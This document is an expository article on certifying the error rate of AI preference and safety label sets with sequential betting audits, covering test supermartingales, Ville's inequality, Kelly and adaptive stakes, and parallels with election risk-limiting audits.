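# Certifying the error rate of AI preference and safety labels with sequential betting audits

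## What a label audit certifies and why labels are checked one at a time

A label audit is a statistical check on a finished collection of labels, the recorded judgements that developers use to train and test AI models. An auditor draws labels at random, asks a reviewer to judge each item afresh, and uses the disagreements to decide whether the whole collection is accurate enough to use. In a sequential betting audit, the auditor draws one label at a time and keeps a running score of the evidence. The audit ends when the score is high enough to conclude, to a stated standard of proof, that the share of wrong labels is below a limit fixed in advance. If the score never reaches that standard, the reviewer ends up checking every label. Statisticians devised the method to check election results, where the records being checked are votes.

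### Preference labels, safety labels and their uses

A preference label records which of two or more model responses an annotator judged better. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. One response just says yes, while the other warns that the combination can harm the kidneys and suggests asking a pharmacist. The annotator picks the second, and the record holds the question, the two responses and the choice. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, consists of such records, with crowdworkers making the choices (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). Labels can also come from AI feedback or automatic task checkers, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists alongside human raters.

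A safety label records whether an annotator judged a prompt or response to be harmful or against a policy. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the model explains. The annotator checks the exchange against the written policy, finds that the policy permits help with lockouts, and marks the response as allowed.

Preference labels feed a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sets it out, developers first fine-tune a model on curated answers, then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and finally train the main model to produce responses that score well. The reward model usually learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

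P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, so a reversed label pushes the two scores in the wrong direction. Safety labels similarly train classifiers to predict the label an annotator would give a new prompt or response, and developers use these classifiers to filter a model's inputs and outputs. People are still paid to make some of these judgements. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection and safety evaluation among its crowd workers' tasks.

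Wrong labels do measurable harm, though the effect is clearer in testing than in training. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched HH-RLHF for errors, using an AI model to judge what counted as one. Correcting the errors they found in the training data raised a retrained model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. In the test data, three models disagreed with the recorded choice about 37% of the time overall, but 73% to 83% of the time on the confirmed errors. Unless the models and the AI judge share the same bias, models lose marks on those items for choosing the better answer.

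### The terms of the claim

An audit concerns one label set: a fixed, finite list of N labelled items. The annotator is the person or model that made the original label. The reviewer is the person, panel or model that checks a sampled label during the audit, and the reviewer's verdict is the reference label. An original label is wrong when it differs from its reference label, which gives the error rate:

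p = (number of items whose label differs from the reference label) / N

The count runs over the whole set. For items that the reviewer never sees, it uses the verdict that the reviewer would have given.

Before drawing the first label to check, the auditor fixes a threshold, ε, and a risk limit, α. The audit tests whether the label set's error rate is below the threshold. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit certifies a set whose error rate is at or above the threshold. For example, if there are 20,000 labels and both numbers are 5%, a set with 1,000 or more wrong labels has at most a one in twenty chance of passing.

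MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, an explainer updated in September 2026, notes that many people mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. The limit is the maximum chance that a bad set passes the audit, however common bad sets are. If a supplier delivered only bad sets, up to 5% of them would pass under a 5% limit, and every set that passed would be bad.

The definition of a wrong label relies on the convention that the reviewer's verdict is correct. Election auditors use the same convention. Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, treats the hand tally as the truth while granting that hand counts contain mistakes. The convention is harder to accept for preferences because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, two reasonable annotators may disagree. It also requires a fixed list of possible verdicts. The labelling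 guideline in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) allows four: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both fail. An annotator who chose A where the reviewer sees a tie has made an error, unless the auditor adopts a more lenient rule before the audit begins.

The error rate also gives every error the same weight. Song and colleagues found HH-RLHF records in which raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal, and each of these counts as much as a mistake between two nearly equal answers. Wildlife data illustrate how misleading equal weighting can be. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared submitted species labels from Kenya with experts' corrections. The submitted labels implied a biodiversity score of 8.16, and the corrected ones 4.94. Confusing cattle with lions inflates such a score far more than confusing two common, closely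 related species, but the error rate counts each as one error.

### Estimating, testing and finding errors

"How good are these labels?" can mean several things, and each calls for a different procedure.

An auditor who wants to know the error rate itself has to estimate it to within a margin, which takes many reviews. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that for a batch of 1,000 labels of which 5% are wrong, 100 reviews leave a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and 200 reviews leave a margin of 2.75. Lin and colleagues wanted a margin of 2 points on 33,403 wildlife labels. An existing method that lets the auditor stop at any time needed a median of 4,021 reviews, while their own method, which prioritizes the most uncertain labels, needed 603.

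Testing whether the error rate is below a threshold is a narrower task than estimating the rate. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the threshold is 5%, the auditor can certify the set without learning whether the rate is 1% or 2%. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling, a manufacturing technique used only to accept or reject a batch, needed up to 50% fewer reviews than estimation with comparable guarantees.

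Finding wrong labels to repair is different from measuring the error rate, because the best way to find them is to look where errors are likely, and a sample drawn that way does not represent the whole set. Song and colleagues flagged pairs in the HH-RLHF test data whose labels looked unusual compared with those of similar prompts. Their AI judge rated 31.5% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 18.4% of labels drawn at random. Treating the flagged pairs as a fair sample would therefore overstate the error rate by about 70%. Repairing every error the search finds also leaves the error rate among the remaining labels unknown.

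A sequential betting audit tests the claim that the label error rate is below a threshold. It also produces an estimate of that rate and a few corrected labels, but its guarantee covers only that claim about the threshold.

### Why checking one at a time saves work

Suppose the auditor fixes the number of reviews in advance and the threshold is a 5% error rate. If a set is exactly at the threshold, the chance that 59 randomly drawn labels are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. (This and the calculations below assume the set is large enough that removing a few labels hardly changes it.) So an auditor who checks 59 labels and finds no errors can certify the set at a risk limit of 5%.

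This plan often fails to certify good sets. If 2% of the labels are wrong, well under the threshold, the reviewer still has a 70% chance of finding at least one error among the 59 labels, and the plan doesn't cover what to do next. According to Stark, early work on election audits had the same gap. It gave the sample size needed to find at least one error in a bad count, but no instructions for what to do after finding one.

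A larger fixed sample allows for a few errors, but the auditor must then check all of it even when the first hundred labels would have been enough to decide. The right sample size depends on the error rate, which nobody knows at the start. Checking labels one at a time avoids having to guess the size, because the auditor can pass a very clean set early and check more labels in a doubtful one.

Klie and colleagues measured the saving from checking labels one at a time on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews in which about 2% of the labels are wrong. They set the unacceptable error rate at 5% and allowed a 20% chance of accepting a batch that bad, a much looser standard than a risk limit of 5%. The fixed plan required checking 305 reviews. A sequential plan capped at roughly that size required 155 on average and still accepted the labels most of the time. Without the cap, the average was 620, so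 the saving depended on the cap. More than 6% of the sentences in CoNLL 2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, contain an error. Rejecting that dataset took about 92 sentences, a figure that shouldn't be used to estimate how many checks it takes to accept one.

### Why stopping at will breaks ordinary tests

An auditor who is free to stop early can approve a bad set of labels. Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong and the auditor stops as soon as the running error rate is under 5%. The first label has a 94% chance of being correct, in which case the running error rate is zero and the auditor approves the set after one review. If the first label is wrong, twenty correct ones in a row bring the rate down to 1 in 21, which is also under 5%.

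No careful auditor would stop after one label, but proper statistical tests fail in the same way when the auditor repeats them. Return to the plan of 59 reviews and suppose the reviewer finds one error. It seems natural to extend the sample to 93 and allow one error, and after that to 124 and allow two. Each of these is a valid test at the 5% level for an auditor who settled on that sample size from the start. For a set exactly at the 5% threshold, the chances of wrongly certifying are:

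| Labels reviewed | Errors allowed | Chance if this is the only test | Chance by this point if the auditor tries each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |

Each extra test is another chance for a lucky sample to pass, and the auditor stops at the first pass. With no limit on the number of draws, an auditor who repeated such a test after every label would almost certainly end up certifying a set whose true error rate is exactly at the threshold.

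An auditor who checks the result after every label needs a guarantee that covers all the checks together. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) distinguishes ordinary confidence intervals from confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with 95% probability at any one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each draw, and with 95% probability all of those intervals contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the whole interval lies below the threshold, and the chance of wrongly certifying the labels stays within the risk limit. A betting audit provides the same guarantee with a score that behaves like a gambler's fortune. At a risk limit of 5%, it certifies the labels once the score reaches 20 times its starting value.

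### Certify or relabel everything

A valid test doesn't specify what to do if the evidence never becomes strong enough. In elections, a risk-limiting audit either confirms the reported result on strong evidence or continues to a full hand count. California has required hand counts in a random 1% of precincts since 1965, but Stark observed that no flat percentage short of 100% gives high confidence in every contest. He proposed presuming the outcome wrong until the sample shows otherwise. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) reported the first live uses, in four contests across three counties in 2008. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) explains that the simplest widely tried version uses a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and by August 2026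 seven states required them, according to the MIT Election Lab.

The label version starts from the presumption that the set is bad, meaning p ≥ ε, and runs as follows:

1. The auditor freezes the label set and fixes the threshold, the risk limit and the rules for review.
2. The auditor draws one item at random from those not yet reviewed, and the reviewer gives it a reference label.
3. The auditor compares the two labels and updates the score.
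4. If the score is high enough, the auditor certifies that the error rate is below the threshold. Otherwise the auditor returns to step 2.
5. If the items run out first, the reviewer has relabelled the whole set. The error rate is then known exactly, and the reference labels replace the originals.

A bad set therefore has at least a 1 − α chance of being fully relabelled. A few errors in the sample only delay the certificate, so a good set with unusually many early errors needs extra reviews but can still pass.

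The closest election procedure is in *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025). It compares the voting machine's record of each sampled ballot with a human reading of that ballot, and tests whether the share of mismatches is below the smallest share that could have changed the winner. In a label audit, the original label corresponds to the machine's record, the reference label to the human reading, and the error rate to the share of mismatches. The owner of a label set has to choose the threshold, because there is no margin of victory to determine it.

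Fully relabelling HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs at two minutes each would take 5,360 hours. The owner of a label set may still choose to relabel everything before an audit finishes. In elections, as Waudby-Smith and colleagues note, officials can stop sampling at any point and count everything by hand without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result, since a full count cannot confirm one. Discarding the label set doesn't raise the risk either, because a discarded set never receives a certificate. But starting a new audit of the same set after a discouraging one does. With two independent attempts at a risk limit of 5%, a bad set's chance of passing at least once can reach 9.75%.

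## The betting test on a fixed label set

The procedure above needs a rule for updating the score and a level at which to certify, and both come from a gambling game. The auditor starts with a fortune of 1 and, before each draw, bets part of it that the next label will be correct. The odds would be fair if the error rate were exactly at the threshold. On a bad set they are fair or worse, so the auditor can't expect to make money with any betting strategy. On a good set, correct labels turn up more often than they would at the threshold, so sensible bets make the fortune grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the set is good. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) develops this approach for averages of any bounded numbers, including numbers drawn without replacement from a fixed list, as in a label audit.

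### How each review changes the score

Let X_j be 1 if the jth label drawn is correct and 0 if wrong. The average of X over the whole set is the share of correct labels, 1 − p. The auditor tries to reject the hypothesis that this average is at most 1 − ε. With 10,000 labels and a threshold of 5%, the hypothesis is that at most 9,500 labels are correct, or that at least 500 are wrong.

The score T starts at 1, and each review multiplies it by a factor:

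T_j = T_{j−1} × (1 + λ_j (X_j − μ_j))

Here μ_j is the share of correct labels that would remain among the undrawn items if the set were exactly at the threshold:

μ_j = (N(1 − ε) − (X_1 + … + X_{j−1})) / (N − j + 1)

The numerator is the number of correct labels still to be found, and the denominator is the number of labels still to be drawn. At the first draw from the 10,000 labels, μ_1 is 0.95. Suppose the reviewer has checked 5,000 labels and found 100 errors. If the set had exactly 500 errors, the other 400 would have to be among the remaining 5,000 labels, so μ has fallen to 0.92. A correct label now raises the score more than at the start, because correct labels are now less likely under the hypothesis. After only a few hundred checks, μ has hardly changed.

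The formula also covers cases where the reviews settle the question with certainty. Once the reviewer has found more than 9,500 correct labels, μ_j is negative, which no set of labels could produce, so the hypothesis is false and the auditor can certify. If the reviewer finds 500 errors, μ_j is 1 or more and no further label can raise the score.

The stake, λ_j, sets the size of the bet. A stake of zero leaves the score unchanged whatever the reviewer finds. A wrong label multiplies the score by 1 − λ_jμ_j, so the auditor loses a fraction λ_jμ_j of it. At the largest permitted stake, 1/μ_j, one wrong label reduces the score to zero. A larger stake could make it negative.

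The auditor may use everything seen so far to choose the stake, but must fix it before seeing the reviewer's verdict on the next label. An auditor who saw the verdict first could set the stake to zero for every error, and the score would then rise on any label set.

### Why the score is not expected to grow on a bad set

Suppose the set is bad, so that at most a share 1 − ε of its labels are correct. After j − 1 draws, the share of correct labels among the undrawn items is then at most μ_j, because μ_j is what that share would be if the set were only just bad. The auditor picks uniformly from the undrawn items, so this share is also the chance that the next label is correct. The average factor is therefore

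1 + λ_j × (chance that the next label is correct − μ_j) ≤ 1

This holds for every possible history of the audit, since λ_j is never negative and the auditor has already fixed it. A nonnegative score that starts at 1 and has this property is a test supermartingale. If the error rate equals the threshold, the average factor is exactly 1 and the score is a test martingale. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for this kind of hypothesis has the form above, so designing the test means choosing the stakes.

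If a set's error rate is well above the threshold, the game is much worse than fair for the auditor. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong and the auditor uses a stake of 0.63, each review multiplies the expected score by about 0.968. After 100 reviews, the expected score is 0.04.

The only randomness in this argument is the order of the draws. As Waudby-Smith and Ramdas stress, the numbers on the list are fixed, and the method assumes nothing about how they arose. The guarantee is the same even if one careless annotator made all the errors or the errors all concern a single type of prompt. It does require that every undrawn item be equally likely to come next and that an item's reference label not depend on when the item is drawn. A labelling pipeline can break these conditions.

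### From a fair game to a risk limit

The auditor certifies when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%. The justification is a theorem known as Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. If the set is bad,

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose an auditor stops betting as soon as the score reaches 20, by setting every later stake to zero. This is allowed because it depends only on labels already reviewed, so the expected final score is still at most 1. Every audit that reaches 20 then finishes with a score of at least 20. If more than one audit in twenty did so, the average final score would be above 1, even if all the others finished at zero. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%.

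*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity averaging at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more at a single moment chosen in advance. Ville's inequality applies the same bound to the highest point the score ever reaches. Unlike with the repeated fixed-size tests of the previous section, the auditor may therefore check the score after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20, even if later labels would have brought it back down.

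The true chance of certifying a bad set is usually somewhat below α. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation. If b is the score needed to certify, then

1 = b × P(the score reaches b) + V + D + R

V is the average amount by which the score exceeds b when it crosses, counting zero for audits that never cross. D is the total expected loss, up to the crossing, from bets that are worse than fair. R is the average final score, counting zero for audits that cross. None of the three can be negative, so the chance of reaching b is at most 1/b.

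Their one-step example illustrates every term in the equation. A score of 1 moves to 4 with probability 0.1, stays at 1 with probability 0.3, and falls to 0 with probability 0.6. If certification requires a score of 3, Ville's inequality bounds the chance of certification at one in three, but the actual chance is 10%. With these values, the equation is 1 = 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3.

An auditor could use some of this slack. De la Peña and colleagues show that an auditor who commits to a maximum number of reviews can sometimes certify at a score below 1/α without exceeding the risk limit. The guarantee may fail if the audit runs past that maximum. The lower threshold must also keep the risk within the limit for every possible bad set, and showing this takes more work than it does for the simple rule of stopping at 1/α.

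### Two stakes on a set of 10,000 labels

If N = 10,000, the threshold and risk limit are both 5%, and the auditor always uses the largest stake, then the first correct label multiplies the score by 1/0.95, or 1.053. After 59 correct labels in a row, the score is 20.8 and the auditor certifies. This is the same as the earlier plan of 59 clean reviews, which has a 1/20.8, or 4.8%, chance of passing a set at the threshold. That chance is below 5% only because the score jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it.

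Because the auditor has bet everything, a single error before the 59th label multiplies the score by zero. Later labels can't raise it, so the audit can then end only if the owner abandons it or the reviews establish with certainty whether the set is bad. The zero itself isn't evidence that the set is bad.

The largest stake looks attractive because it gives the highest expected score after the next draw. Stark points out that choosing stakes this way leads to ruin, and that the auditor should aim for the fastest long-run growth instead. The average logarithm of the factor measures this growth, because the logarithms of successive factors add up. For a true error rate p, the stake that maximizes it at the start of the audit is

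λ = (ε − p) / (ε(1 − ε))

For a true error rate of 2%, this gives 0.03/0.0475, or 0.632. A correct label then multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or 1.032, and an error multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. It takes about 30 correct labels to offset one error.

With this stake, and ignoring the small changes in μ_j, the auditor can certify after 97 reviews with no errors, 127 with one, 158 with two, 188 with three or 249 with five. Taking the finite list into account reduces the error-free requirement to 96 reviews. The single-use tests in the previous section needed only 59, 93 and 124 reviews for zero, one and two errors. The betting test needs 34 to 38 more in each case because it lets the auditor continue after an error without exceeding the risk limit.

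The 5% limit is also close to the true risk here. The score can cross 20 only on a correct label, which raises it to at most 20.6. If the labels were drawn from a very long list, a set exactly at the threshold would therefore pass between 4.8% and 5% of the time.

### How many reviews to expect

The logarithm of the score starts at 0 and has to reach ln(1/α), which is 3.00 for a risk limit of 5%. With the best stake for the true error rate p, each review adds on average

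D(p) = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell a set with error rate p from a set at the threshold. Dividing the distance by the average step gives the expected number of reviews:

expected reviews ≈ ln(1/α) / D(p)

At a true rate of 2%, D is 0.01214, so the estimated average is 2.996/0.01214, or about 247 reviews. The exact average is higher by at most three reviews because the score usually ends a little above 20. The table gives figures for other error rates, again without adjusting for the finite list.

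| True error rate | Best stake | Factor for a correct label | Factor for an error | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.053 | 1.053 | 0 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.842 | 1.042 | 0.2 | 121 |
| 2% | 0.632 | 1.032 | 0.4 | 247 |
| 3% | 0.421 | 1.021 | 0.6 | 613 |
| 4% | 0.211 | 1.011 | 0.8 | about 2,660 |
| 4.5% | 0.105 | 1.005 | 0.9 | about 11,000 |

The numbers climb steeply because a set just under the threshold looks almost the same as one just over it. In 100 reviews, a set at the 5% threshold has five errors on average and a set with a 4% error rate has four, but chance alone often produces a bigger difference. The auditor therefore has to bet cautiously, which keeps the gains small. With the typical number of errors, 100 reviews multiply the score by about 12 if the true rate is 1%, by 3.4 if it is 2%, and by only 1.12 if it is 4%.

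Near the threshold, D(p) is roughly (ε − p)²/(2ε(1 − ε)), so halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold makes the audit about four times as long. For example, raising the true rate from 3% to 4% halves the gap and increases the expected number of reviews from 613 to 2,660.

Tightening the risk limit adds far fewer reviews. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the target from 3.00 to 4.61 and the number of reviews by about 54%, from 247 to 379 at a true error rate of 2%.

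Ignoring that the list is finite makes little difference in the upper rows of the table but a large one in the lower rows. The last row gives more reviews than there are labels. As an audit of 10,000 labels with 4% errors goes on, the undrawn labels would need an ever higher error rate for the hypothesis to remain true, so each correct label counts for more. By a rough calculation, this lowers the average from 2,660 reviews to around 2,000, still a fifth of the set.

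No other test could do much better when draws are independent. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any sequential test that keeps to the risk limit, and is certain to certify a good set eventually, needs at least ln(1/α)/D(p) reviews on average. Sampling without replacement can need fewer reviews because the draws are then not independent. The table also assumes that the auditor knows the true error rate and picks the stake to suit it, which is optimistic because the rate is unknown in a real audit. The paper shows that, without this knowledge, the number of reviews any single test needs must at times grow faster than 1/D(p) as the true rate approaches the threshold. The extra factor is of order log log(1/D(p)), which grows extremely slowly.

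### Wald's test as a fixed stake

Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test compares the claim that a share η of the labels are correct with the claim that a share μ are. After each review, it updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the first claim to their probability under the second. A correct label multiplies the ratio by η/μ, and an error multiplies it by (1 − η)/(1 − μ).

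With η = 0.98 and μ = 0.95, these factors are 1.032 and 0.4, the same as in the example above. Stark shows that the match is general. Wald's ratio is the betting score with the stake

λ = (η/μ − 1) / (1 − μ)

Choosing a stake therefore means guessing the true share of correct labels. A fixed guess gives a fixed stake when the auditor draws with replacement, because μ never changes. If the auditor draws without replacement, μ_j changes between draws, so betting with a fixed guess differs slightly from betting a fixed stake.

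Wald also proved that if the guess is right, no valid sequential test needs fewer reviews on average. A wrong guess makes the audit longer. Suppose the auditor uses the stake for a 2% error rate throughout and draws with replacement. If the true rate is 1%, the audit takes about 139 reviews on average, compared with 121 with the right stake. If the true rate is 3%, it takes about 1,120 instead of 613. If the true rate is above 3.3%, the losses from errors outweigh the gains from correct labels, and the score tends towards zero even though the set is good. The test may then never certify, as Stark warns. On a finite list the falling μ_j eventually helps, but only after many reviews. A wrong guess never raises the risk above the limit, so the auditor can use a rule that adapts the stake to the errors found so far.

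Lindeman and Stark (2012) give an election audit of this type that officials can run with pencil and paper. If a candidate reportedly won 60% of the valid votes, officials draw ballots at random and test the claim that the true share is 59% against the possibility of a tie. Each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.18, and each vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. For a risk limit of 10%, the audit confirms the result once the score passes 9.9. Fourteen votes for the winner in a row would be enough.

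In that audit, the expected number of ballots is 120 if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 for 55% and 3,860 for 52%. Halving the lead over 50% from ten points to five quadruples the number of ballots, as in the label table. The increase from 55% to 52% is larger than that pattern would predict because the officials test a share one point below the reported one, which makes much more difference when the lead is only two points.

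In the election version, officials also abandon the audit and count every ballot by hand if the score drops below 0.011. If the winner's true share is at least the share they are testing, the chance of an unnecessary full count is at most 1%. The owner of a label set could adopt a similar rule for abandoning an audit and relabelling everything.

### A running upper bound on the error rate

The test gives a yes-or-no answer about one threshold, but the auditor can use the same reviews to find a range of plausible error rates. The auditor keeps a separate score for each candidate rate e, using e in place of ε, and updates every score after each review. When a candidate's score reaches 1/α, the auditor rules that rate out. The sets of rates remaining after each review form a confidence sequence.

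Suppose the reviewer has checked 250 labels and found three errors, and the auditor has used the stake suited to a true rate of 2% in each of these games. The score is about 138 for a 5% error rate and just above 20 for a 4% rate, so the auditor can rule out every rate of 4.0% or more.

Running hundreds of tests doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only one of the candidates is the true error rate. The range excludes the true rate only if the score for that rate reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to 5%, regardless of what happens in the other games.

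Waudby-Smith and colleagues show how this bounds the auditor's risk. If the auditor certifies a bad set, the whole range is below the threshold while the true rate is at or above it. The range therefore excludes the true rate, which happens in at most 5% of audits. They also note that using the range takes no more reviews than using the ordinary score, because the range drops below the threshold at the same review at which the score reaches 1/α.

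A confidence sequence is more flexible after that point. An auditor who has certified a set at 5% may keep reviewing and later report an error rate below 4% without having named 4% in advance, because the guarantee covers every rate and every stopping point together. The auditor can also report the strength of the evidence at any time as 1/T, where T is the score. This is an upper limit on the chance that a bad set would ever reach a score that high. A score of 8, for example, gives 12.5%.

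The range above starts at zero because the auditor has bet only that the error rate is below each candidate rate. To get a lower bound above zero, the auditor also has to bet that the error rate is above each candidate. Lin and colleagues bet in both directions in their audits of wildlife labels, giving each direction half of the permitted risk, so a score must reach 2/α, or 40, rather than 20. With everything else unchanged, the higher threshold takes about 23% more reviews.

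Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, show that for independent draws, the ranges from betting come close to the smallest width that any valid method could achieve, apart from a factor of two and a term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

### What the risk limit does not mean

The chance that a certified set is bad can be higher than the risk limit. Suppose 1,000 sets are audited at a 5% limit and 800 of them are bad. Up to 5% of the bad sets, or 40, pass. Suppose also that 90% of the 200 good sets, or 180, pass before their owners run out of money for reviews. If 40 bad sets pass, they make up 18% of the 220 certified sets.

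In general, if a share π of the submitted sets are bad and a share w of the good ones pass, the share of certified sets that are bad is at most

απ / (απ + w(1 − π))

With the same audit, the share of certified sets that are bad depends on the share of submitted sets that are bad. If only 10% of submitted sets are bad, at most 0.6% of the certified ones are. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) makes the same point about science. The chance that a positive finding is true depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true and how often studies detect them, as well as on the significance level.

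The 18% is an upper limit because the 5% chance of passing applies to the worst case, a bad set exactly at the threshold. Sets with many errors hardly ever pass. Under the plan of 59 clean reviews, a set with a 10% error rate has a 0.2% chance, so very few bad sets will get through if most of a supplier's are that bad. The rate could come close to 18% if the supplier's bad sets are all slightly over the threshold.

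An auditor who wants at most 5% of certified sets to be bad can lower the risk limit. If 80% of submitted sets are bad and 90% of good sets still pass, the limit would have to be about 1.2%, which takes about 50% more reviews. This calculation requires a rough estimate of what share of submitted sets are bad, which the audit of a single set doesn't provide.

In a Bayesian audit, the auditor states in advance how likely each error rate is, updates those probabilities with each review, and stops when the probability that the set's error rate exceeds the threshold is small enough. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) calls the permitted probability of accepting a wrong election result a "Bayesian risk limit", to distinguish it from the ordinary risk limit. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) explains that the Bayesian limit applies to a weighted average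 of the risks across the possible ways the result could be wrong, whereas the ordinary limit applies to the maximum. An audit can therefore meet a Bayesian limit of 5% even though the risk for a very close election is higher. For labels, the equivalent of a very close election is a set with an error rate just over the threshold.

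## Adapting the stake and choosing which labels to check

The review counts above assume that the auditor knows the true error rate and sets the stake to match. In a real audit, the auditor learns the rate from the reviews and adjusts the stake along the way. The auditor can also select doubtful labels more often than others. Adjusting the stake needs no correction, but unequal selection does, and that correction can restrict the stake enough to cancel the benefit of checking more doubtful labels.

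### Why the best next bet leads to ruin

The largest stake gives the highest expected score after the next draw, but a single error reduces the score to zero. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, the threshold is 5% and the auditor keeps betting for 100 reviews. The expected score is then about 22 with the largest stake and 6.5 with the stake of 0.632 from the earlier example. With the largest stake, the score reaches 169 in the 13% of audits in which the reviewer finds no errors and is zero in the other 87%.

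The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, instead maximizes long-run growth, measured by the average logarithm of the factor:

g(λ) = (1 − p) ln(1 + λε) + p ln(1 − λ(1 − ε))

With the largest stake, the second logarithm is minus infinity. For labels, the formula in the previous section gives the stake that maximizes g. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains that maximizing g also comes close to minimizing the expected time to reach a high target.

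Betting too much does more harm than betting too little. In the example, betting half the Kelly stake raises the expected number of reviews from 247 to about 364. Betting one and a half times the Kelly stake makes g slightly negative, so the score tends to shrink even though the set is good.

### Learning the stake from the reviews

ALPHA, Stark's adaptive version of Wald's test, replaces the unknown share of correct labels with a running estimate:

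η_j = (d η_0 + X_1 + … + X_{j−1}) / (d + j − 1)

Here η_0 is the auditor's initial guess, which is given the weight of d reviews. With η_0 = 0.98 and d = 100, the auditor starts as if the reviewer had already checked 100 labels and found two errors. The earlier formula for Wald's test then converts the estimate to a stake, with η_j and μ_j in place of η and μ.

ALPHA also keeps the estimate between μ_j + c/√(d + j − 1) and 1, where c is a small constant such as half the gap between η_0 and the initial μ. The lower limit keeps the auditor betting a little even after a bad run.

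The table shows the stake after 50 reviews for a large set, with a 5% threshold and an initial guess that 98% of the labels are correct. The starting stake is 0.63.

| d | Stake after no errors | Stake after three errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

A small d lets the auditor react quickly, but also makes it easier to overreact to chance. Three errors in 50 could easily be bad luck in a set with a 2% error rate, yet with d = 10 the auditor almost stops betting. A large d keeps the auditor closer to the initial guess, which helps if the guess is good but delays the correction if it is bad.

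Stark measured this trade-off in simulated election audits, averaging 1,000 runs for each setting. When the winner's true share of the vote and the initial guess were both 55%, the audits needed an average of 822 ballots with d = 10, 608 with d = 1,000 and 598 with a fixed guess. Raising the initial guess to 70% increased the averages to 950 with d = 10 and 7,434 with d = 1,000. With the guess fixed at 70%, at least one run needed more than 10 million ballots. A small d thus needs about a third more ballots when the guess is right, but far fewer when it is badly wrong.

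Some stake rules designed for general data suit labels poorly. AGRAPA, a rule from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, divides the estimated gap between the true mean and the hypothesized one by the estimated variance plus the square of the gap. This approximates the Kelly stake when each bet changes the score only slightly, but a single error causes a large loss, which the approximation underestimates. With a 2% error rate and a 5% threshold, the rule therefore gives a stake of 1.46, above the permitted maximum of 1.05. The rule includes a cap, which the auditor can set at any fraction of the maximum. A cap at half the maximum gives about 258 expected reviews, close to the ideal 247, while a cap at 90% makes the score shrink in the long run.

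### Why a bad guess doesn't weaken the guarantee

For the guarantee to hold, the auditor must fix each stake before seeing the next verdict, but need not estimate the error rate well. The auditor may therefore base the stake on past audits, the supplier's claims or an AI model's predictions, and may switch between them partway through. If a supplier claims a 0.1% error rate and the true rate is 6%, an auditor who believes the claim will bet heavily and soon lose.

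However, the auditor can't run several rules side by side and use whichever score ends up highest, because this can nearly double the risk, just as auditing the same set twice can. The auditor can instead use a weighted average of the scores, with the weights chosen in advance, because an average of test supermartingales is also a test supermartingale.

The mixture method applies this idea to every possible constant stake. It works like splitting the starting fortune among many gamblers, each of whom always bets the same stake, and adding up their winnings. The gamblers with good stakes soon hold most of the money. Shekhar and Ramdas rely on this method for their near-optimality result. After n independent draws, the logarithm of the mixture's score is at most ln n + 2 below that of the Kelly stake. For 250 reviews this bound is 7.5, more than twice the 3.00 that the auditor needs to certify,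 so it guarantees little for a short audit. Only in a long audit does the bound become small compared with the growth of the score. Stark's simulations, which use a different rule, suggest that the loss from not knowing the best stake in advance is usually much smaller.

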